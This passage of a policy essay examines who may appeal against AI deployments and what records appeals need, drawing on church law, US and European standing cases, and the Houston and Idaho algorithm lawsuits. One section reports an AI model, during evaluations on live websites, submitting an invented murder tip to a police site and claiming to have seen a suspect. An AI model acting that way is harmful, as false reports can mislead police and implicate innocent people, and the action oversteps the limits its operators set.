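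Permission in advance would help Ines most. If the *Duffield* questions applied to the software, the city would have to say how many honest people it would wrongly deprive of money, how serious that loss would be for someone paying rent, why it needed this software, and what benefit would outweigh the harm. The question about harm would need rewriting, because the church version is about harm to a building's significance. The chancellor considers harm to people only when weighing the reasons for a change.

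A presumption in favour of leaving things as they are protects claimants before the software is deployed, but once it has run for two years, the same presumption favours keeping it. Permission that expired after a fixed period would solve this, because the city would have to justify the software again using real error rates.

Requiring permission for every piece of software would be slow and expensive. The Church of England avoids the same problem with church buildings by sorting changes into groups. Parishes can carry out routine repairs without asking anyone, and can make some modest changes with written permission from an archdeacon, a senior priest. All other changes go to the chancellor. A city could likewise buy a spelling checker without permission but still need permission for software that stops payments.

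### Where the comparison fails

Bishops obey Rome because they accept its authority. Buffalo's parishioners also tried the civil courts, but a New York court dismissed their case in September 2025, citing a long-standing rule against judges interfering in how a hierarchical church governs itself (*Vatican Revokes Multiple Parish Fund Transfers in Buffalo Diocese*, National Catholic Register). The Vatican could still order Fisher to back down. Most companies have no higher authority that would take up an outsider's complaint. A board of directors can overrule a chief executive, but it answers to shareholders and has no duty to hear people harmed by the company's software.

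A single hierarchy also makes the remedy simple, because the bishop who issued the decree can withdraw it. The decision to run an AI system, however, may be spread across a developer, a deployer and a cloud provider, and the reviewer may have authority over only one of them. Labanca contrasts church law, which concentrates power, with modern states, which divide it among separate branches. He notes that a plan for local administrative courts, which Paul VI favoured in the 1960s, was never carried out. Catholics everywhere therefore have to take such cases to one court in Rome. A single court would be a poor model for handling complaints about software, since one city might produce thousands of them.

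Because they share a faith, a bishop and his parishioners can disagree about a closure while agreeing that the Church exists for the salvation of souls, which the *Code of Canon Law* calls its supreme law. A lender and an applicant rejected by its software have no such shared purpose, so a reviewer would need a standard from elsewhere, such as a statute. Parishioners also know one another and meet every week, so they can organise an appeal or occupy a building much more easily than people scored by the same software, who have usually never met.

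Finally, a diocese doesn't lose business to competitors while Rome considers an appeal. A company that had to wait sixteen months, as Holy Trinity's parishioners did, could fairly complain that its competitors had gone ahead, unless the same rule applied to all of them. Ines's city couldn't make that complaint, because nobody else pays its housing benefit.

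## Who should be allowed to appeal?

When a bishop closes a parish, each parishioner can appeal, and the parishioners are easy to identify. The people affected by an AI system are harder to identify, and some never learn that it exists. The rules on standing, which vary widely between countries, determine which of them can challenge it.

Three hypothetical people each want to challenge the use of an AI system as well as its effect on them. Karl, a baker, applies to a government scheme for a small-business loan, and a model rejects his application. Ruth, a 55-year-old bookkeeper, is looking for work but never sees a public hospital's job advertisement, because the hospital paid a social network to show it only to people under 50. Nadia lives beside a railway station where the police have announced that they will switch on facial recognition next month.

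### The American test

In a US federal court, they would have to pass the test that the Supreme Court set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a different case from the 1990 ruling on which decisions a court will review. A claimant must show that:

- she has suffered an injury that is concrete and personal to her, or will do so imminently;
- the defendant's conduct caused it;
- a ruling in her favour would probably put it right.

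The wildlife group objected that the government was funding projects abroad without checking their effect on endangered species. Two of its members had travelled to see the animals' habitats and hoped to return, but had no definite plans, so the Court held that they faced no imminent harm. The Court ruled against the group even though Congress had passed a law allowing anyone to sue.

Karl easily has standing to sue over his own loan. But a claimant needs standing for each remedy separately, and to get an order against future use of the model, he must show that it is likely to injure him again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), Adolph Lyons, whom police had choked during a traffic stop, could seek damages but not an order restricting chokeholds, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. Karl would have to show that he will soon reapply and face the same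 model, so even the person with the clearest injury may be unable to challenge the deployment.

The Court tightened the test further in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged his name as a possible match for one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared only first and last names, much like the software that stopped Ines's payment. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts on their files. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages for the inaccurate alerts. The alerts on the other 6,332 people had stayed in TransUnion's database, and the majority compared them to an insulting letter that the writer never sends.

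According to Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent, in FindLaw's copy of the ruling, Sandra Cortez had already sued TransUnion over the same product. The jury awarded her damages and added a handwritten note urging TransUnion to revamp its business practices, but the company still didn't start comparing birth dates.

Ruth is in a similar position to Neuhtah Opiotennione, who was 55 and looking for a flat around Washington when several property companies aimed their Facebook advertisements at people aged 50 and under. In *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeal court, held that she had no standing. The judges reasoned that the age limit alone hadn't injured her personally, since millions of other people hadn't seen the advertisements either. She had never asked the companies for information, which was available on their websites.

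She also couldn't show that she would have seen the advertisements without the age limit. The companies had used other criteria too, such as an interest in pets or luxury goods, and Facebook's own machine-learning algorithm then chose who in the target group saw each one. The algorithm made her claim harder to prove because it added another step between the companies' instruction and the result. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that supported her, describes the case on its page *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company, et al* as an example of "digital redlining", the use of technology to perpetuate discrimination.

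Rosemarie Vargas did better in another federal appeal court, the Ninth Circuit. She and a friend of a different race ran the same housing search on Facebook at the same time, and the friend saw advertisements that Vargas did not. The judges held in *Rosemarie Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2023) that losing housing information and opportunities was a concrete injury, whether or not she could later prove her whole case. Ruth could ask a younger friend to search for bookkeeping jobs alongside her, but she would first have to suspect that her age affected which jobs she was shown.

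Nadia's main obstacle is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers and campaigners with contacts abroad challenged a surveillance law on the day it was enacted, and the Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" to give them standing. Their injury was too speculative because it depended on the government targeting their contacts and a special court approving the surveillance, among other things. Some had already paid to protect their conversations, but the Court held that people can't create standing by spending money to guard against a speculative harm.

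Nadia's case depends on fewer guesses. If she walks through the station every morning, the cameras will almost certainly scan her, though a judge would still have to accept that a scan is a concrete injury. Her case is harder if she complains that the software may mistake her for a suspect. Suppose 20,000 people each pass the cameras 500 times a year, and the software wrongly flags one pass in 100,000. The police can expect about 100 false alerts a year, but Nadia's own chance of being wrongly flagged that year is about 1 in 200. Because the risk to each resident is so low, under *Clapper* they may have to wait until the software wrongly flags one of them.

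State courts don't have to follow the federal test. The law firm BCLP predicted in its article *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that more claimants without a real-world injury would sue in state court. Inside Class Actions' *Fourth Circuit Remands Class Action to State Court* (2023) describes a case about a website that demanded six digits of the claimant's Social Security number. The claimant himself questioned his federal standing and got the case sent back to state court.

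### Britain and Europe

British judges ask whether a claimant for judicial review has "a sufficient interest" in the matter, and they often consider this together with the strength of the case. In 1994 the High Court let a campaign group, the World Development Movement, challenge British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia, partly because nobody else was likely to do so, and the group won. Karl, Ruth and Nadia would probably all have a sufficient interest. But judicial review covers only public functions, so if a private bank had refused Karl, he would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. The Human Rights Act has a stricter test, because only a "victim" of the breach can bring a claim under it.

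The EU's own courts are much stricter about who can bring a challenge. An individual can usually challenge an EU institution's decision only if it was addressed to her or is of "direct and individual concern" to her. In *Plaumann* (1963), a German importer objected to a European Commission decision about the duty on clementines. The Court of Justice held that the decision didn't concern him individually, because anyone could take up importing clementines.

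If EU institutions ran all three systems, Karl could contest the refusal addressed to him, but probably not the choice to use the model on every applicant. Ruth and Nadia would struggle to show that they differed from everyone else in their position. The more people a deployment affects, the harder it is for any one of them to pass this test. Since 2009 a looser rule has covered some general measures that need no further decision to take effect, and Nadia might be able to use it. Neither rule applies to a city or a national police force, whose decisions people challenge in national courts.

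The European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims against 46 countries, also requires a victim but applies this rule less strictly to secret surveillance. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it let a magazine editor challenge Russia's phone-tapping law without proof that anyone had tapped his phone, because the law covered every phone user and Russia gave them no effective way to find out whether they had been tapped. The judges in *Clapper* took nearly the opposite view, holding that courts should not let someone sue just because nobody could otherwise.

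### When an organisation appeals for others

The 43 cases that Pi and colleagues studied help explain why group standing matters. Individuals usually started the challenge when a system had tangibly harmed identifiable people. Public-interest groups acted when the harm was diffuse or hard to trace to one victim, and unions and groups of employees sometimes acted before any harm had occurred.

Article 80 of the GDPR gives such groups two routes. People can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, as the Uber drivers in France did. Each country may also choose to let organisations act without anyone's authorisation, though they can't claim compensation that way. In a case German consumer organisations brought against Meta, the Court of Justice held in 2022 that an organisation using this second route needn't name anyone affected. This would help Ruth, because the organisation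 could act even if she never found out about the advertisement. Britain decided in 2021 not to adopt the second route.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved organisations seek an order to stop a company's unlawful practice, or compensation for its customers. To get an order, they don't have to prove that any consumer lost money. Karl could benefit if a private lender had refused him, but the directive wouldn't normally help Nadia against the police.

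Discrimination law offers Ruth another route. A Belgian equality body sued a company whose director had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants to fit garage doors. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination even though nobody had identified a rejected applicant. It added in 2020 that countries may let associations sue in such cases, but don't have to.

Environmental law has the broadest rules on who can appeal. Under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that most European countries have joined, environmental organisations that meet national requirements can challenge the permits for many large projects without having to prove a sufficient interest. The procedure must not be "prohibitively expensive", so in England and Wales an individual who loses generally pays no more than £5,000 towards the other side's costs. The EU also lets members of the public ask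 its institutions to reconsider some environmental decisions if 4,000 people support the request, including at least 250 from each of five member states. A similar rule for AI would let people appeal by showing that a deployment matters to many of them, without first finding the person it affects most.

The European Court of Human Rights has shown the clearest preference for a group over individuals. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women and four individual women argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The judges rejected the four women's complaints because none had shown that she was personally affected severely enough. They let the association's complaint proceed and ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

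An association can bring such a case if it is lawfully established, has a dedicated purpose of defending those people's human rights, and is genuinely qualified to represent them. It doesn't have to show that any member could have sued alone. This exception would help Nadia's neighbours, because the 100 false alerts expected among them are much easier to prove than the risk to any one of them. But the judges tied it to the special features of climate change, and in 2025 they refused to extend it to associations complaining about toxic waste near Naples. A group challenging an AI system will therefore probably need a statute that allows it to sue.

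### People who don't know they were affected

Group standing helps only if the group can find out about the system. Pittsburgh used a predictive policing algorithm for about 20 months before the public learned of it in October 2018. Even people who know that something has gone wrong may need to find out how it affected them before they can get standing. Inside Class Actions' *Standing in the Dark* (2025) describes a lawsuit over driving licence numbers stolen from an insurer. Two customers who said they had found their numbers on the dark web had standing, but two other victims of the same breach did not. The majority in *TransUnion* also doubted that someone could have standing based on a risk she hadn't known about.

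A recent incident shows that harm from an AI system can fall far outside the ordinary appeal routes. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that at about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description.

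Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October and published an account on 9 October. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The tip seems to have done little damage, but suppose a detective had read it and questioned a man who lived on that street. He would have had no account with Anthropic and no decision from it to contest, and he might never have learned why the police questioned him. The victim's family would have known no more than he did. For 72 days nobody could have appealed, however broad the rule on who may appeal, because not even Anthropic had noticed what had happened.

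The deployment decision here was Anthropic's choice to let a model act on live websites during tests. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers other cases, including some on government websites, and describes the impact as minimal. Anthropic notified each agency involved but didn't name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but someone who had used one of those websites still couldn't tell whether the incident affected her.

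A right to appeal needs a duty to notify the people harmed. The company should tell those it can identify, publish a notice for those it can't, and accept appeals for a fixed period after that. If publicity would expose a security flaw, the company could tell a regulator immediately and the public once the flaw is fixed.

### Victims who have no dealings with the developer

The man on that street would have had only one company to complain about, but with a general-purpose model there may be several. Suppose a debt collector rents a model from a developer and uses it to build an assistant that sends its letters. The assistant confuses Helen with someone who has the same name and tells her employer that she owes $9,000. Helen has never dealt with the debt collector or the developer, and the letter doesn't mention the model or its developer.

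Colorado's human review wouldn't help her, because only someone who received an adverse decision can ask for it. If she sued the developer, an American court would also consider whether the developer caused her injury. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, an injury doesn't give a person standing to sue if it results from the independent action of someone who isn't before the court, and the developer could blame the debt collector for failing to check its letters.

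A similar question arose in accident law in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). A New York court let a driver sue the manufacturer of his car after a defective wheel collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. His right to sue depended on whether the manufacturer could foresee the danger, not on whether they had a contract. A similar standing rule for AI could also cover bystanders, such as the pedestrian whom Cruise's driverless taxi dragged along a San Francisco street.

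Helen's first appeal should go to the debt collector, which chose to send letters without checking them. But if 500 companies use the same model and each gets two complaints about confused names, none of them will see a pattern. The developer could see it if it received all 1,000 complaints. Each deployer should therefore have to pass complaints on to the developer and tell people like Helen whose model it used. If the developer was at fault, she could then appeal against its decision to keep supplying the model for that purpose.

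### Four possible rules

A legislature could choose among four rules, each wider than the one before.

| Who may appeal? | Karl | Ruth | Nadia | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people directly affected | Yes | Only if she can prove she would have seen the advertisement | Not until the cameras scan her | Someone has to suffer harm first |
| People at risk as well | Yes, including over future applications | Yes, if she is looking for such work | Yes, before the cameras start | They have to know about the system |
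| Organisations acting for them as well | Yes | Yes, even if she never finds out | Yes | Someone has to decide which groups qualify |
| Anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak or self-interested appeals |

The narrowest rule has some advantages, because someone who has lost money or a job brings facts that a campaigner may lack, and the reviewer can check the argument against a real case. But it works badly for a decision that the police haven't yet carried out and could still easily change, since Nadia would have to wait for a false match before she could appeal.

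Wider rules on who can appeal need not bring a flood of cases, which is the usual objection to them. Germany lets recognised environmental groups challenge permits without showing that they were harmed themselves. In a 2018 study for the government's environmental advisers, Alexander Schmidt and Michael Zschiesche counted about 35 such cases a year between 2013 and 2016. The country's administrative courts receive more than 100,000 new cases a year. The groups won at least partly in nearly half of their cases. They have little money and tend to spend it on cases they can win.

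In California, by contrast, private enforcers sent businesses more than 4,000 notices of alleged Proposition 65 violations in 2023. The law requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects, and it lets anyone sue in the public interest and keep a quarter of the penalty. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison proves little by itself, but it suggests that money attracts more cases than open standing does. Someone appealing only to have a deployment changed or stopped would receive no money. One appeal by an organisation could also replace thousands of separate ones about the same model.

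A company might use an appeal to delay a competitor's product. Limiting appeals to injured parties doesn't prevent this, because a competitor that loses business is injured too. Data-processing companies brought the 1970 case that established the American injury requirement, because they wanted to stop banks from selling the same service. According to the Federal Judicial Center, many lawyers and scholars criticised the ruling because they thought Congress had meant to let citizens enforce some regulatory programmes without a specific injury. The test let the competitors sue but made it harder for the public to do so. The Representative Actions Directive addresses the problem more directly by barring anyone from funding a compensation claim against their own competitor. An AI law could copy that rule and make every appellant disclose who is paying.

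The objection that some groups represent nobody is harder to answer. Some of Nadia's neighbours may want the cameras because of thefts at the station, and a civil liberties group could appeal in the residents' name without asking them. In 2022 the English High Court held that the Good Law Project, a campaign group, had no standing to challenge how ministers had filled certain public jobs. The judges said a group can't gain standing to challenge every public error just by stating its aims broadly. They accepted that the Runnymede Trust, which works specifically on racial equality, had standing for the part of the case about the equality duty.

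The requirements in *KlimaSeniorinnen* would exclude a group that formed last week for a single lawsuit and has no connection with the people affected. Reviewers could also give public notice of an appeal, so that residents who like the cameras can argue for them. If a group loses or settles, other people should keep their own claims. With these safeguards, the third rule is the best of the four for appeals that a reviewer must decide. Masaar's *Redress and Remedy*, a set of recommendations on AI, likewise favours letting civil society organisations represent consumers.

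The argument against letting anyone appeal is partly about democracy. The majority in *TransUnion* held that elected governments should choose which violations to pursue, because private claimants are accountable to nobody. This is a serious objection to letting anyone sue, but a weaker one to letting anyone send evidence to a regulator, which still chooses what to pursue. The people who know most about a faulty system may be employees it has never harmed. Until late September, for example, the only evidence that the Philadelphia tip came from an AI model was in Anthropic's logs, where only someone inside the company could have found it.

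## What records does an appeal need?

Anthropic could trace the false murder tip to its own model because it had kept logs. People who appeal against an AI system need records like these, and usually only the organisation they are appealing against has them. If that organisation never made the records or has deleted them, a person with a valid complaint may be unable to prove it.

### Three layers of records

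The *case record* covers one decision. It contains the data that went into the system, the version of the model used, the output, and the reasons given to the person affected. If an employee reviewed the output, it also contains what that employee saw and did. A complete case record lets an appellant prove that the deployer had a fact wrong, or that the reviewer never opened the appellant's file.

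The *system record* covers everyone the software has assessed. It sets out what the software is for, how it performed in tests, how often it is wrong and for which groups, how many people have complained, and how many decisions the deployer has reversed. An appellant needs it to prove that her case is one of many. She can hardly compile it herself, because she knows only about her own case and perhaps a few neighbours'.

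The *deployment record* documents the decision to use the software. It lists who approved the decision, what evidence they had, which alternatives they rejected, and what would make them withdraw the software. An appellant can use the record to prove that the organisation knew about a danger or never checked for one. The organisation should add to the record whenever it extends the software's use or keeps using it after a warning.

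### One appeal, with the records removed

Suppose Ines appeals against both the stopped payment and the city's use of the fraud software, and the city hands over all its records. The case record lists earnings of $1,900 a month from a bakery where she has never worked. Version 3.2 of the software gave her a fraud score of 0.74, above the threshold of 0.6. An officer had her file open for 40 seconds before confirming the stop.

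According to the system record, the city stopped 4,000 payments in a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. People with two surnames, like Ines, account for 1,000 of the stops and 400 of the errors, so 40 per cent of their stops were wrong, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else's. By April, 60 people had complained that the software had confused them with somebody else.

The deployment record contains a memo in which the head of benefits approves the software and cites only the vendor's brochure. A test report describing the surname problem is in the same folder. The head of benefits had turned down a version that matched people by tax number because it cost $80,000 more. He had also promised the council he would withdraw the software if more than 10 per cent of its flags proved wrong.

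With all these records, Ines has a strong case on both counts. Each row of the table removes only one of them.

| Missing record | What Ines can no longer prove |
|---|---|
| The earnings data | That the city confused her with someone else. She has to prove that she has no hidden job, which is much harder |
| The model version | That the software that flagged her is still in use, if the city says it has fixed the fault |
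| The log of the officer's actions | That nobody properly reviewed her case |
| Error rates by group | That the software is worse for people with two surnames |
| The complaints | That the city knew about the fault by April and carried on |
| The approval memo and test report | That the head of benefits had a warning and approved the software without mentioning it |
| The rejected alternative | That the city could have avoided the mix-ups for $80,000 |
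| The withdrawal condition | That the city has broken its own promise |

Ines could get her payment back without the records in the last five rows, because the earnings data is enough for that. Her appeal against the software depends almost entirely on those records. If the law gives people only their own files, they will win back payments but rarely be able to challenge the software.

### Houston's secret scores

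In 2011 Houston's school district began rating teachers partly by a "value-added" score, meant to measure how much a teacher improved pupils' test results compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

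The teachers' union and several teachers sued. The district conceded that no teacher could reproduce her own score, and it didn't check the scores itself. The teachers' expert witness couldn't reproduce them either, although he had seen far more of the code than a teacher could. Scores ran to two decimal places, so an error of a hundredth of a point could move someone into a lower category. The district had told teachers that it wouldn't promptly correct an individual score. Correcting one would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's score too.

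The teachers relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeal court overturned the dismissals. The Houston judge thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, since a drug test is at least a widely accepted way of measuring something physical.

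In May 2017 the judge refused to dismiss this part of the case. The district had argued that the teachers couldn't put SAS out of business by making it reveal its trade secrets. The judge answered that when a public body makes such decisions by secret algorithm, the court should overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The teachers also argued that the scores were volatile and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes. The judge rejected this claim even assuming it was true, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". In his court, the missing case record helped the teachers more than a good deal of evidence about the system did. A reviewer with power to consider the merits might have given that evidence more weight than the missing record.

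The district settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge those scores. The district had already stopped using SAS's scores the year before, but the settlement, which the teachers won by asking to check their own scores, restricts how it may use any similar system in future.

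### Idaho's budget formula

Medicaid recipients in Idaho obtained much more of the system record. They are adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community, and the state sets an annual care budget for each of them. Assessors score the person's needs, and software converts the scores into dollars. When budgets fell in 2011, recipients sued, and their lawyers learned how the state had built its formula.

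The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) reports that the state started with 3,512 people's records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had missing data or an ID number that matched nobody, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The software ultimately used 733 records. State officials expected the formula to give between 10 and 15 per cent of people too small a budget, but never checked the actual percentage. While staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62 per cent of the ones they reconsidered.

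Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and violated due process. His ruling went further than the one in Houston a year later. The lawyers could hardly have won it without the state's data.

A programme manager testified that Idaho had meant to test the formula regularly but stopped on legal advice during the case. That advice makes sense for a defendant, since a bad result would have helped the other side. But the threat of appeals can then discourage the tests that appellants need, unless the law requires testing.

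The recipients also had limited access to their case records. Assessors filled in a scoring booklet of about 20 pages and copied the scores by hand onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Recipients could look at their questions and answers but not copy them, and the state barred the booklet from appeal hearings. The booklet's publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn what to answer. Using the *Mathews* factors, Winmill weighed those concerns against the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care and found that the ban violated due process. A protective order, which limits who may see a document and what they may do with it, could cover the few pages that mattered.

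The parties settled, and Idaho chose a new assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, but the same dispute began again. The assessment's publisher, a professional association called AAIDD, refused to let recipients see the user's manual, although it was selling the manual on its website, as the US District Court for the District of Idaho noted in 2023. The state argued that its budget notices already gave people everything they needed, according to the court's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*. Judge Candy Dale held that keeping the manual from people throughout an appeal "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reported. She told the parties to plan for disclosing it under conditions, according to Lutz (2023), in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*.

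AAIDD then stopped working with Idaho. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) found the state in contempt for missing its deadline to replace the old formula, which it was still using nine years after losing the case. Winmill didn't blame the state for choosing the tool. A working group that included the recipients' lawyers had looked at three tools, and apparently nobody had asked whether people could see the manual. As of late 2025, Idaho had yet to introduce a fair system, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

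A buyer can ask a vendor that question for free before signing the contract. Once the software is running, the vendor can withdraw, and the people who won the right to see the manual may still be subject to the formula they sued over.

### The €10 phone contract

European law deals with trade secrets differently. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the bureau had reached that result, it cited trade secrets and refused to tell her enough to verify the result. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice.

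In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled a woman to an explanation of the procedure and principles a credit bureau had actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow it. The Court suggested that the bureau might tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

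A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access when a trade secret was at risk, but the Court held that a country can't settle the question in advance.

In Houston the secret was protected but the policy was at risk. In Europe a neutral person reads the secret and weighs it, which is better for someone who wants to know what happened to her. But the ruling concerns her own data, so it gives her no right to the bureau's error rates, and the explanation the Court suggested is also limited.

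### Why an explanation is not enough

Suppose the city tells Ines that the software would have cleared her if her rent had been $10 a month lower. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*. A $10 difference in rent doesn't make someone a fraudster, so the software seems to be wrong about either Ines or a nearly identical person with the lower rent. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such an explanation, even combined with sound common sense, shows only that there is an error somewhere near her case, and most models have errors somewhere.

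They reach a similar result for LIME, a popular method that fits a simple straight-line model to the software's behaviour around one person. LIME might show that the software raises a fraud score when someone has held the same job for longer, which looks backwards. That would mean the software's estimate is off for somebody like Ines, but the error might be too small to change any decision, including hers.

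The case record is more useful to Ines because she can use it to prove that the bakery earnings aren't hers. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to rerun the model with corrected data, which would show whether the mistake changed the result.

They also want deployers to report whether equally good models disagree about a person. Suppose the city trains 100 versions of its software, varying only choices that nobody has a reason to prefer, such as the random starting point. Seventy versions flag Ines and 30 clear her. If flagging her is what the facts warrant, the 30 are wrong. If clearing her is, the 70 are wrong. Either way, a version picked at random has at least this chance of being wrong about her:

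$$\min(0.70,\ 0.30) = 0.30$$

The calculation assumes that the city has her facts right and has no good reason to prefer the version it bought. It also concerns what the known facts warrant, which isn't quite the same as whether she committed fraud. A tribunal should still want to see the figure.

Discrimination is harder to detect from these explanations when it depends on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a Black woman but accept her if she were a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would not change the decision. Huang and Grote point out that the number of explanations needed to rule this out grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. For ten characteristics that the model shouldn't use, each with two possible values, a deployer would have to send 1,023 explanations, which none is likely to do.

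Huang and Grote propose letting the person choose which questions to put to the model. She could query it several times, but only up to a limit, because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer other people's data. She would therefore have to choose her queries well, so they suggest giving her a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge. That would be expensive, but the Idaho evidence supports it. Almost 39 per cent of recipients there had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the budget notice. Winmill ordered the state to secure a competent helper for each person before confirming a cut. The state now plans to pay and train such helpers, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

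Explanations are still useful. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn a decision, and an explanation that takes little work to produce is often enough to start a review. A deployer could send everyone a short explanation and give the full case record to anyone who then asks for a review.

### Judging a decision on the reasons given at the time

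Most explanation software runs after the decision, which also creates a legal problem. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), American courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. Otherwise, officials could decide carelessly and have their lawyers come up with better reasons later.

The rule applies to large policy choices too. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the US transportation secretary had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without explaining why. When campaigners sued, the government produced sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court would not rely on them and sent the case back for a review of the papers the secretary had when he made the decision. It added that the judge could call officials to testify if those papers didn't show the reasons for the decision.

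English judges let a public body clarify its reasons but rarely let it replace them. In *Ermakov* (1995), Westminster council told a family by letter that it wouldn't house them because it wasn't satisfied that relatives had harassed them. It later told the court that its real reason was different. The Court of Appeal held the council to the reason in its letter.

Ines's city therefore couldn't defend the head of benefits' memo with a favourable study it commissioned after she sued. It could make a new decision based on the study, which she would have to challenge separately. Suppose the officer wrote "undeclared earnings" in March, but in September the city's new explanation tool indicates that her address was the main factor. The city can't present that result as the officer's reason, but Ines might use it to argue that he didn't know why the software had flagged her.

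The rule applies mainly in legality review. In a merits appeal, both sides can usually bring new evidence, so Ines can submit payslips that the city never asked for. The rule mostly doesn't bind private companies, but if an American employer keeps changing its reasons for rejecting someone, that person can use the changes as evidence that the reasons were a pretext.

### How long do the records last?

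The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, the logs must also identify who checked each match. The developer must prepare technical documentation covering the system's purpose, its tests, and its accuracy for the groups it will be used on. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. In Colorado, developers and deployers must keep records for three years.

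| Who keeps it | What | Minimum time | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU developer | Technical documentation | 10 years | When the system goes on the market |
| EU developer and deployer | Automatic logs under their control | 6 months | When the system creates the log |
| Colorado developer | Version identifiers, changelogs, notices of important updates | 3 years | When the developer creates the record |
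| Colorado deployer | Records needed to show that it obeyed the act | 3 years | On the date of the decision |

In Europe, general documents about an AI system can outlast the logged evidence about any one person by more than nine years. A German who learns in January 2028 that a private company's system has wronged her can normally sue until the end of 2031, but the company might delete the logs in July 2028 without breaking any rule in the AI Act. Regulators can demand both the documents and the logs, but the Act gives her no right to see either.

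Three years is long enough for some American claims. Maya, the rejected tenant in Denver, has two years to sue under the federal Fair Housing Act. Someone refused a loan has five years under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so by the fourth year the lender may have lawfully deleted the file. (Federal rules on credit records are shorter still, at 25 months.)

The two retention periods in Colorado's act can also end years apart. Suppose a developer writes the documentation for a screening tool in January 2027, and Maya's landlord is still using that version when it rejects her in December 2029. The landlord must keep its records until December 2032, but the developer may delete the documentation a month after she is rejected. The act doesn't require anyone to keep error rates either. A landlord can prove that it complied by producing the notices it sent, which don't show whether the tool works.

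A better rule would base the deletion deadline on the last date anyone could sue over the decision, and suspend it for any case under appeal. Parts of this rule already exist. American litigants must preserve evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, Ines could ask the city to keep data about her that she needs for a legal claim, even if the city no longer needs it. But she has to ask before the city deletes it, and the right covers only her own data.

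### When the system is a language model

The fraud software would give Ines the same score if it were run again. If the city instead used a language model to read claimants' letters and recommend whether to stop their payments, the same letter could produce different recommendations, because such models usually pick each word partly at random.

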